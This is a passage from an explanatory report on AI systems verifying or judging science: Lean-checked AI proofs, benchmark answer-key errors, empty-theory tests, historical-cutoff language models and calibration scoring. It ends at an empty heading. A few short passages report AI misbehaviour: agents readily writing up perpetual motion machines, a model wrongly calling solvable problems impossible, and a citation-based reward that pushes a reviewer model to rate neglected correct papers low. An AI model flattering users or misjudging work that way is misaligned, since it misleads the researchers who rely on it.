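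Claude found the new algorithm while working on something else. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead showed that the problem was easier than people had assumed, in a session of 16 million tokens with no human input. Agents were much more compliant when researchers asked them to write up perpetual motion machines.

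In September 2026, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and extended it and took full responsibility for the paper. After they finished writing, Anthropic used a model to verify the main results with Lean, a program that checks proofs. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month. Gasarch suggested a new conjecture that 3SUM's exponent can't go below 1.5, "at least until AI gives" an algorithm with an exponent of 1.499999.

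### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions, such as a cube in three. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that you can get from any corner of a polytope to any other by following at most n − d edges, where n is the number of faces and d is the number of dimensions. For a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions, that limit is three edges, exactly the number needed to get from one corner to the opposite one.

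On his page *The Hirsch conjecture*, Francisco Santos recalls announcing a counterexample in May 2010. It exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%, so attention moved to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some fixed polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, limits the number of edges on the shortest path between any two corners of a polytope. This matters for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under many constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In its textbook form, the method walks along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner, so it can't be fast in every case if even the shortest path is sometimes extremely long.

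Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that some researchers expected the weaker conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes an open online collaboration he ran in 2010 "to prove or disprove" it. In February 2026, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* proved a relaxed version in which the path may also cut through the polytope's interior. A forecaster might have taken that result as a sign that the original was more likely to be true. Black and Xue (2026), in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, still treated it as an open question that July.

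On 24 November, OpenAI released one of its models' disproof of a conjecture. The disproof constructs polytopes whose longest walks outgrow every polynomial. Huiberts reports that the smallest example has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody could check one by counting edges. She had not read the proof when she wrote about it, but said, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." Four days after the release, Kalai called the conjecture false. A colleague of his was planning an online seminar to study the results.

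### How much trust does a proof replace?

To use Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. The author's reputation and the quality of the prose don't affect the result. Lean would have rejected the proofs that models confidently wrote for false competition theorems.

A check this strict can overcome a very low base rate. In the invented example, only 5 of 1,000 proposals were correct. If the judge approved 90% of the correct proposals and one in a million of the wrong ones, more than 99.9% of approvals would be right, and it would no longer matter much whether the proposals came from professors or retired engineers.

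However, neither result is a clean test of whether experts will accept an implausible claim without trusting its source. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis was implausible, but two respected specialists vouched for it before the Lean proof existed. Huiberts accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture because of Lean, but she and her colleagues had not considered it implausible.

A third result comes closer. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Gasarch's old notes describe this hypothesis as widely believed too. OpenAI announced a refutation in late October. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, called the hypothesis "toast" in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), although he had not verified the proof himself. Even he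 had evidence beyond Lean, because Anthropic had released its own proof and two other researchers had posted simpler ones.

Experts still need to know whether a particular result has passed the check. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's selection from OpenAI's mathematics papers, covers 103 groups of results. He quotes OpenAI's warning that not all of them have formal proofs and that some of those without "could have issues". A formal proof also helps only once somebody has run it through a checker. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, reports that OpenAI posted a formal proof of that result in December without doing so.

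### The statement and the claim

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the author's claim. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, because those numbers can't be negative, so a careless formula may be true for an uninteresting reason. A theorem about all objects of some kind is also trivially true if the definition accidentally excludes everything.

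These mistakes could undo much of the benefit. Suppose that 1% of the wrong proposals in the invented example came with a valid proof of something other than what their authors claimed. If a judge approved every proposal with a valid proof, and 90% of the correct proposals had one, only about 31% of the approvals would be right, even though Lean had checked every proof correctly.

In the autumn results, the differences between the formal statements and the published claims seem harmless. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT gives a slightly weaker limit on running time than the paper does. For 3SUM and APSP, the Lean proofs cover the main results about whole numbers but not the paper's versions for real numbers, which still rest on the written proof.

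A correct statement can also be narrower than the claim people care about. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture doesn't show that the simplex method is slow, though someone might read it that way. Huiberts explains that working versions of the method don't follow the textbook walk. They slightly alter the constraints or costs, among other tricks, and she and her colleagues had already proved that one such version runs in polynomial time. Checking the formal proof wouldn't correct the misreading, because the proof doesn't cover how people use the simplex method.

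The engineer could easily make the same mistake with his theory of the vacuum. A model could help him write a valid Lean proof that his formula gives a number within a millionth of the measured one. But the theorem would be about arithmetic, and he would still have no evidence that the vacuum produces the number the way he describes.

### When the answer key is wrong

Physicists can check a calculation without a formal proof by redoing it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems supplied by specialists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Most had numerical answers that a model could not guess. One concerned the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

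The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every such case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that experts found broken evaluations when they re-marked answers to other physics benchmarks.

This kind of correction is possible only when something other than expert opinion can settle a disagreement. In the tests that compared models with conference reviewers, a model would have lost a point for being right when the reviewers were wrong. Chandra and colleagues could redo the calculation. They could still have missed errors that Astra shared with the answer key, since they had no reason to recheck answers that matched. Two independent calculations are unlikely to go wrong in exactly the same way, but some of the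 specialists had used AI tools for their own solutions, so the calculations were not always independent.

Without web search, Astra failed on three more problems and wrongly dismissed two of them as impossible to solve. The researchers could tell this was wrong because they had the solutions, but someone working on an unsolved problem might have believed the model and given up.

### A test that an empty theory can pass

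An automated test can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows this with chaotic systems, which follow exact equations but are very hard to predict far ahead. Scientists often try to describe such a system with fewer variables. A standard requirement, called closure, is that the simpler description can predict its own future without information from the full one.

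The researchers tried a description that turns every state of the system into zero, so its prediction that the next value will be zero is always right. It passed the closure test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems, although it contains no information about any of them. It failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem at zero, not because the test detected the missing information.

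The researchers then added a second test, which checks whether one can recover chosen measurements of the original system from the simpler description. Leaving out some technical details, the score is

score = 1 − (error of the recovered measurements) / (error from always guessing their average).

A perfect description scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer can't score above 0. To pass, a description had to score above 0.5, and the empty description failed on all 129 systems.

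The researchers also checked that their tests could accept a good description, since a test that rejects everything would have caught the empty one too. They built 24 systems for which they knew the right simpler description. Closure alone accepted 47 of 72 empty or misleading candidates, while the two tests together rejected all 72 and accepted all 24 correct descriptions. When the software had to estimate the descriptions from data, only 17 of 24 passed. On the published chaotic systems, it never found a useful description that passed, so nobody knows whether the tests would accept a correct one there.

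Another experiment in the study resembles the argument for cold fusion that a gap between input and output suggests an unknown source. A test for statistical significance alone flagged small calibration errors as discoveries when nothing was missing. The researchers fixed this by also requiring the gap to be large compared with the noise. Their method still detected a quantity they had deliberately hidden, and estimated it at 1.192 (the true value was 1.200).

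A test that rejects empty candidates can still accept wrong ones. The researchers also examined features inside language models, which people often label by the words that activate them most. A standard test for such labels rejected all 16 fake features. But when the researchers removed real features that had passed, only 45% of those they could evaluate had the specific effect on predictions that their labels implied.

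### Ideas without a quick check

Most disputed ideas about the world can't be checked by anything like a Lean proof. Chandra and colleagues point out that even in theoretical physics, somebody has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation before there is an answer to check. They find current agents much weaker at choosing interesting problems, or switching to an easier one when stuck, than at solving the problems they are given.

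Calculation can still expose errors in an empirical claim quickly. It showed that ordinary fusion would have released far more neutrons than were detected if it had produced the heat claimed for cold fusion, and that the tidal forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents. But the continents were moving, so a correct calculation can lead people to reject a true theory if they treat one part of it as the whole. Confirming an empirical claim usually takes much longer, as it did with the bacterial theory of ulcers.

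A model could at least calculate how surprising the eight-digit match of the engineer's formula is. If someone tried ten million formulas for the inverse of the constant, with values spread evenly between 100 and 200, about one would match that well by luck, and a computer can try that many in seconds. The model would therefore need a count of the formulas he tried, or could have tried, before he found this one. If there were millions, the match is no evidence for his theory. If there were only a few, luck is a poor explanation, but testing whether the vacuum works as he describes would still take an experiment.

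## Can past discoveries be used to test an AI assistant?

Scientists have since settled many old disputes that nobody could have resolved with a proof or a quick calculation. Asking an ordinary model to judge the ideas in these disputes doesn't work as a test, because its training text includes the outcomes. A model that approves of Wegener's theory of continental drift, which specialists once rejected, may only be repeating what geologists have written since the 1960s. It could sort every famous case correctly, from stomach bacteria to N-rays, and still be no help with a theory that nobody has tested.

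A model tested on past discoveries may have learned their outcomes in training, a problem called hindsight contamination. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that this also affects historical research, because a modern model's apparent foresight could be memorised hindsight. Removing Wegener's name from a test about continental drift wouldn't be enough, because the training data also contains the facts that decided the dispute. A model trained on evidence that the Atlantic floor is spreading can infer that an unnamed meteorologist was right about the continents. To prevent that, a researcher would have to disguise the continents as well, which would leave little evidence to judge.

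### Disguised disputes

An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the study in which an empty theory passed a standard test, describes an attempt at such a disguise. The researchers gave two rival explanations to a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2025. They asked which one was the reinterpretation, roughly the one that changes the basic description of a system instead of fitting the evidence into it.

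Three of the disputes were historical. The first was whether distant exploding stars look faint because dark energy speeds up the expansion of the universe or because grey dust dims them. The second was between Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The third was between quasicrystals and Pauling's twinned crystals. The researchers made up two more disputes as controls. They asked about each dispute twelve times in each of three conditions, randomizing the order of the two explanations. Guessing would score 50%.

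| Dispute | Real names | Names disguised | Names disguised, statistics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinning | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Removing the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data made little difference. The researchers concluded that on these episodes the model "behaves as though recalling rather than judging". Relativity was still recognisable when disguised because its formula contains (1 − v²)^(−1/2), a form that renaming the variables does not hide. On the other four disputes, the model was right in 17 of 48 disguised trials (35%), compared with 48% across all five.

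The model's accuracy also fell on the invented disputes, from 83% to 25%, when the researchers changed the names. It could not have read how these disputes ended, so familiar names must have helped in some way other than reminding it of the outcome, perhaps by making the problem easier to follow. The researchers acknowledge that renaming things can lower a model's accuracy even on school arithmetic. Some of the fall on the historical disputes probably has the same cause.

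The experiment was also very small. It used one model, much weaker than the best current ones, and the 60 trials in each condition were five questions asked twelve times each, which is far less evidence than 60 separate disputes. The right answer was always the reinterpretation, which was also the explanation that won in the three historical disputes. A judge who always preferred the bolder idea would therefore have scored 100%, though the same preference would have led that judge to back N-rays and cold fusion.

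Mishra, Sahu and colleagues use a similar disguise in *AInstein*. They turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's vocabulary and ask models to reconstruct the solution. A disguise has to keep enough detail for a model to reason about the problem, but that detail can also reveal which discovery it is. Stronger models will probably recognise more of these episodes, as the small one recognised relativity, so a disguise that works now may not work on next year's models.

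### Telling a modern model to forget

An easier approach is to tell a modern model that the year is 1912 and ask for its opinion. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested something close to this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. Another model, which they had trained to estimate when prose was written, most often dated GPT-4o's continuations to the twenty-first century.

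The researchers compared these estimates with those for real passages of the period, on a scale where 0 means no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one example of period prose and 0.350 after seeing twenty, so more examples did not help. A tiny model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006, though its prose made less sense.

Further training on period text helped a smaller version of GPT-4o, but not enough to fool specialists consistently. The specialists saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a real book. They chose the real one 56% of the time, the retrained model's 30% of the time and GPT-4o's 10% of the time. The questions concerned subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, a disease of malnutrition that doctors often blamed on a fungus. Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers contained a disclaimer,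 such as that something was "not yet known" in 1914, which only someone with later knowledge could write.

Newer models are better at this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. When the models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than those trained only on historical text, but none was fully convincing.

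However, a model could write perfect period prose and still have hindsight, just as an actor playing a geologist in 1912 can get every word right while knowing that the continents move. *Chronologic* also rewards answers that fit what people of the time would have written, including their mistakes. A model could therefore do well on it by dismissing Wegener as his critics did, without showing that it can judge ideas better than they did.

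### Models that have read only old text

The surest remedy is to train a model from scratch on text written before the dispute ended. Luo and colleagues did this with TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They trained it on about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text published from 1700 onwards, mostly books from Harvard's library. They removed catalogue notes, web addresses and other traces of later handling.

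Teaching such a model to answer questions can reintroduce hindsight, because developers usually use example answers written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues instead built every example answer from a document published before 1914. A program rejected any answer containing a word not found in the source passage, apart from simple grammatical words like "the".

They tested for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One test measures how surprising the model finds a description of an event and its date:

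surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

Each halving of the probability adds one to the top of the fraction. TypewriterLM's average surprise began to rise around 1913 and stayed higher for later events. The average stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model. This suggests the cutoff mostly works, but a few leaks might not noticeably change the average.

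In a second test, the researchers asked what each event was and when it happened. They also tested other historical models this way, including GPT-1900, apparently the model that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, calls Machina Mirabilis. The table shows scores for the versions trained to answer questions, under the stricter of two marking rules. The last column instead shows how the basic versions scored on hard multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing would give about 25%.

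| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 0.1% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.0% | 35.6% |

TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168, or seven under the looser rule. But the model recalled only about one in sixteen events from before its cutoff, so it would probably also miss most of the later events that had leaked into its training text. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that started before 1913. The library's records gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

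Talkie's near-perfect result shows how much this test can miss. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its developers found that it had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. Such information can enter the training data when a book from 1925 has a preface from 1960, or when a library has recorded the wrong date. Talkie could still seem convincingly ignorant of later events, and once answered that another world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The developers also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade Talkie's answers during training, and accept that this made some of Talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

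A leak about the United Nations wouldn't matter much in a test about geology, but a few leaked pages on sea-floor spreading could ruin it, and a general check on historical events might miss them. Luo and colleagues warn that later attitudes could also leak in and would be harder to detect than facts.

The larger problem is that these models are not very capable. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on school science questions, and Talkie did only somewhat better. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. The questions are in modern English, which puts the historical models at a disadvantage, but a model that struggles with them is unlikely to judge arguments about convection currents in the Earth's interior well. If it rejected continental drift, nobody could tell whether it was biased against new ideas or had not understood the argument.

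Larger models may be possible. *Introducing talkie*, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, announced plans for a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The Decoder reports their estimate that enough historical text exists to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The quality of the text is also a problem. A model trained on standard computer transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

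Copyright limits which disputes researchers can use. Books and newspapers published before 1931 are easy to obtain in the United States, which is why the training data for most of these models ends by then. Luo and colleagues also list small models with cutoffs up to 1963, and models built for research on finance with cutoffs from 2000 onwards. None has a cutoff in the 1980s, when quasicrystals, the bacterial theory of ulcers and cold fusion were all in dispute.

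### The Einstein Test

Most interest in these models comes from the more ambitious question of whether AI could have made a great discovery itself. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose a formal procedure for testing this. Developers first submit their system and its training method to a committee, which then reveals a past breakthrough that the system must reproduce. The committee supplies everything known before the breakthrough and nothing later. It also supplies the questions that puzzled scientists at the time, such as how light behaves, in words that do not suggest the answer.

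The system can request experiments, and a separate team gives it the results if the experiments would have been possible in that period. The system passes if it produces ideas formally equivalent to the original discovery. It fails if its answer is wrong or incomplete, or if it gives up.

Benrimoh and colleagues worry most that a test will give the system hints. They want historians to recover the questions that discoverers were asking before their discoveries, and they don't want the system even to suspect that an answer exists. This is hard because whoever chooses the questions knows which ones turned out to matter.

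Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses another version of his test, with a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity as the target.

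Hla has come closest to trying this. The science writer Philip Ball described Hla's attempt in *Nature* in 2026, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) summarises Ball's article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Hla trained his model on text from before 1900, then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a person in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. The model once described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. But it mostly failed, and it seemed to imitate the wording of old physics books without following the physics.

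The lift was a big hint, which makes the failure look worse. But if Hla's model is GPT-1900, it can't pass a test in school science either, so its failure is weak evidence of what a stronger model would do. Its one good phrase is weak evidence too, because someone who knows about photons will notice a sentence that seems to describe them, even if most of the others describe nothing recognizable.

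Other researchers doubt that more training text would be enough. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, argues that language models can find patterns in data and derive conclusions from premises, but can't leap to new premises with very little data, as Einstein did. Zhang reports an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues that fits this view. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it came up with a different wrong law for each one.

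That experiment used a model specialised in orbits, so it does not settle what general models can do. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan himself calls this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though he adds that it still drew on ideas in the existing mathematical literature. Zahavy could reply that mathematicians start from agreed axioms, whereas Einstein had to find new ones.

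### Recognising a theory is different from inventing one

The engineer already has a theory and wants to know whether it is any good, so he does not need an AI assistant that could have invented relativity. An assistant that could never have thought of continental drift might still have judged it fairly in 1915.

Zahavy's argument leaves this possibility open. He accepts that a modern model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them. A large part of judging a theory is working out what it implies and comparing that with observations. The Huxiu commentary is more pessimistic, arguing that AI can produce many hypotheses but can't recognise which anomalous one deserves years of work. It offers no experiment to support this.

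*Chronologic* provides some indirect evidence that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. It gave models multiple-choice questions whose options included an authentic answer and poor answers the same models had written earlier. Models that reason before answering could usually tell that their own answers were weaker. The task was to recognise what suited a historical period, so the result may not carry over to scientific theories.

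A test of recognition also needs failed theories, which the Einstein Test lacks. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest treating the greatest insights in history as "a labelled dataset", but every item would have the same label. This matters little when a system has to produce relativity from nothing, because it could hardly do so by luck. But a model that only has to approve or reject theories can get every item right by approving everything.

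Nobody appears to have given a model with a historical cutoff both theories from its time that turned out to be right and theories that failed. Hla used evidence for theories that turned out to be right. Luo's team asked about historical events, and *Chronologic* tested whether answers suited their period.

At Talkie's cutoff, the end of 1930, most American geologists rejected continental drift, and Davis and Barnes had not yet withdrawn their claim that electrons attached to alpha particles at exact voltages. A good judge would give drift the higher probability, although Davis and Barnes had the better standing in their field. To test Talkie on this pair, researchers could take the basic version, without the training that Claude graded, and compare the probabilities it assigns to a favourable and an unfavourable verdict on each theory.

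One pair would prove nothing, since a coin toss would get it right half the time. Even the three correct and two failed ideas among the famous cases would be too few, because a judge who ranked them at random would put all three correct ones on top one time in ten. With ten of each, a random ranking would be perfect about once in 185,000 tries. But historians would have to find twenty disputes that were still open at the cutoff, describe each one using only what people knew then, and include forgotten failures as well as famous ones.

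## What would calibrated openness be, and how could it be tested?

Even with twenty well-chosen historical disputes, researchers would still have to decide what counts as a good answer. A choice between approving and rejecting an idea is too crude, because someone limited to those options in 1926 could not have called continental drift probably wrong but worth investigating.

Laudan, who wanted to drop the word "pseudo-science", made a useful distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Fischer (2026) explains in *Pursuitworthy Experiments* that scientists who accept a theory treat it as if it were true, while scientists who pursue one only work on it. A theory can therefore be worth investigating even if belief in it isn't justified.

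Calibrated openness could mean answering three questions separately: how likely a claim is to be true, what would refute it, and whether it is worth testing. A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often claims are true, so that about one in ten of the claims it gives a 10% chance are true. Openness is the willingness to recommend testing a claim that one thinks is false. An assistant that confuses the three questions may tell the engineer that his theory is right when it has judged only that the theory is interesting, or tell someone with a better idea to give up when it has judged only that the idea is unlikely to be true.

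### When a test is worth its cost

In the simplest case, a test is worthwhile if

probability that the claim is true × value if it is true > cost of the test.

Suppose an idea has a 2% chance of being true, would be worth 1,000 units if true, and would cost 5 units to test. (These figures are invented.) The expected value is 20 units, four times the cost, so the idea is worth testing even though it is almost certainly false. The test would break even at a probability of 0.5%.

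Real tests are imperfect. If this one passes 80% of true ideas and 5% of false ones, only about a quarter of the ideas that pass will be true, so someone should repeat the test before believing the result. Requiring two independent passes lowers the expected value to 12.8 and raises the expected cost to about 5.3, so the idea is still worth testing.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar argument in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903). He said that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, scientists should test the quick one first, even if it seems much less likely. He distrusted estimates of likelihood, which he thought were mostly subjective. The rule above depends on such an estimate, but a rough one is often enough. In the example, a judge who estimates 1% and a judge who estimates 10% should both recommend the test.

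The value is harder to estimate than the probability. Fischer notes that gains in knowledge are hard to compare with money, especially in basic research. The engineer could try to exploit the rule by saying that a correct theory of the vacuum would be worth a billion units, so even a one-in-a-million chance would justify spending almost 1,000. But thousands of other people have theories of the vacuum that would be worth just as much if correct. If 10,000 of these theories contradict one another, at most one can be true, so their average probability is at most one in 10,000. Testing them all would cost 10,000 times as much as testing one, and at most one would succeed.

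A test that takes less time or money can make an unlikely idea worth pursuing, even though it doesn't make the idea more likely to be true. Fischer lists features that make experiments more informative, such as a clear signal, and features that make them cheaper, such as a simple design. Wood's tests of N-rays had both kinds, since swapping a steel file for a piece of wood was easy and the result was clear. An assistant could help the engineer most by finding a test like that. Counting the formulas he could have tried would take an afternoon, so it is worth doing even if his theory has almost no chance of being right.

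### Why a community needs people who back unlikely ideas

Science can benefit when someone pursues an idea that is a poor bet for any one scientist. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them, and "they are still working on the problem" because the structure could only be found by building models.

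In one version of Kitcher's mathematics, a method's chance of success with n people is

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance with unlimited people and k is how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. If only one of the two methods can succeed, the best number of people for the first method, out of N in all, is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and the two methods would succeed 60% and 20% of the time with unlimited people. If all 100 chemists use the better method, their chance of success is about 60%. The best division puts 61 on the better method and 39 on the other, which raises their chance of success to about 74%.

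Kitcher suggests that selfish motives can bring scientists close to a good division of labor. If everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of a prize, some chemists will prefer the less crowded method. With these figures, 15 of them would, and the group would succeed about 70% of the time. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, gives a similar defense of the practice of rewarding only the first discoverer.

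Other philosophers have questioned how well this works in practice. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that the defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that credit spreads through scientists' personal networks, so a poorly connected discoverer may lose the credit to someone who came second. An outsider would then have less reason to take the risk.

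The argument also gives less support to unlikely theories than their proponents might hope. If the second method's chance is 2% instead of 20%, the best division gives it 16 chemists and raises the group's chance of success by only about half a percentage point. Below 0.4%, it should get no chemists. Kitcher's examples were theories with a serious case behind them. He thought geology was better off because Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when most specialists thought it impossible.

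For a widely used AI assistant, the difference between the best choice for one person and the best way to divide a group between methods matters a great deal. If 100 chemists each asked the same model which method was more likely to work, and followed its answer, all of them would use X-rays. The answer would be accurate every time, but it would do less harm if the model added that the other method was also worth some people's time and that few people were using it.

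The main objection is that attention is scarce. Peirce complained of an "overwhelming flood" of hypotheses, and imagined telling a man who claimed he could turn lead into gold, "I haven't time to make gold." The volume has grown since. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) reports that submissions to ICLR rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. According to *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in a year, to more than 4.2 million, and editors found it harder to recruit qualified reviewers.

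This objection changes the cost in the rule but not the rule itself. The invented idea returned 4 units for each unit spent. If reviewers have enough proposals that return 10, the idea should wait, because the cost of testing it includes the better work they would have to put aside. AI assistants reduce the effort needed for first checks, such as a literature search or a rough calculation, but also the effort needed to write the proposals that need checking.

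### Why calibration is not enough

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If 100 of 1,000 ideas are correct, a judge who gives every idea a 10% chance of being correct is calibrated, but those estimates don't help anyone choose which ideas to test.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, penalises this judge. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that each idea is correct and the outcome, which is 1 if the idea was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge can't expect to gain by exaggerating, because stating one's real belief gives the best expected score.

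If a judge uses only a few different probabilities, the score splits into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The calculation starts by grouping ideas that received the same probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its ideas that were correct, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of correct ideas and the base rate, so it is high when the judge has separated correct ideas from incorrect ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so here it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, for every judge.

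| Judge (invented figures) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every idea 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Gives 200 ideas 40% (80 are correct) and 800 ideas 2.5% (20 are correct) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| Makes the same two groups but gives them 80% and 10% | 0.0365 | 0.0225 | 0.104 |
| Gives every idea 0% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.100 |

The third judge sorts ideas as well as the second but rates them far too generously, and so scores slightly worse than the first, who rejects everything. Someone who knew the third judge's bias could correct for it by reading 80% as 40% and 10% as 2.5%. No such correction can help the first judge, whose ratings don't separate correct ideas from wrong ones. An evaluation should therefore report reliability and resolution separately.

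Resolution also has practical value. Suppose a correct idea is worth 1,000 units and a test costs 150, so that testing is worthwhile only for ideas with more than a 15% chance of being correct. The first judge would recommend no tests. The second would recommend 200, which would find 80 correct ideas for a net gain of 50,000 units. Testing all 1,000 ideas would lose 50,000.

The Brier score works badly when correct ideas are very rare. If only 5 of 1,000 ideas are correct, a judge who gives every idea a 0.5% chance of being correct scores 0.004975, and a judge who gives every idea a 0% chance scores 0.005. The scores are nearly the same, even though the second judge has ruled out all five correct ideas. Researchers would still have to count false rejections separately.

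### What should count as being right?

Calculating a Brier score requires a record of which ideas were correct. Citations are a convenient substitute because databases count them automatically. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang et al., 2026) used citations to train an AI reviewer on papers' later influence instead of on reviewers' opinions at the time.

They first trained a small open model on reviews of 16,861 machine-learning papers. They then had it rate accepted papers from 1 to 10 and rewarded it for matching a target score, which was the paper's citation count divided by five and capped at 10. The model earned a bonus for giving at least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations.

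The team tested the model on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected but that later appeared elsewhere. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.61 with later citations. On the 1,000 most cited papers, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.49 for the original reviewers. But simple statistical methods, using features such as topic, year, venue and authors, reached 0.53 on the same 1,000 papers. Predicting citations better than reviewers evidently doesn't require much understanding of whether a paper is right.

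The model was also worse at finding neglected papers than the correlations suggest. Of the 211 papers with at least 29 citations, it gave only about 20 (9.5%) a score of 7 or higher, so an editor who relied on it would have missed the rest. The human reviewers had given that score to about 3 (1.4%).

Rasool and colleagues accept that citations measure attention, not rigour or novelty, and that training on citations and then testing on them is circular. They recommend the score only as an optional signal for editors. The problem is worse for unconventional ideas, because a correct paper that nobody cites for ten years has a target of 0. The training reward would be 8.2 for rating it 1 and close to the minimum for rating it 8. A wrong idea that causes a sensation can collect citations quickly, including from people who refute it.

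The test also leaves out most of the failures. Of the 10,253 rejected papers in the data, fewer than a quarter later appeared elsewhere, and the test covers only those. Like a list of famous rejections, they can't be used to measure how often the model would praise a paper that deserved to fail. The training method doesn't depend on citations, however, so a developer could replace them with experimental results.

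### Separating flattery from reasonable deference

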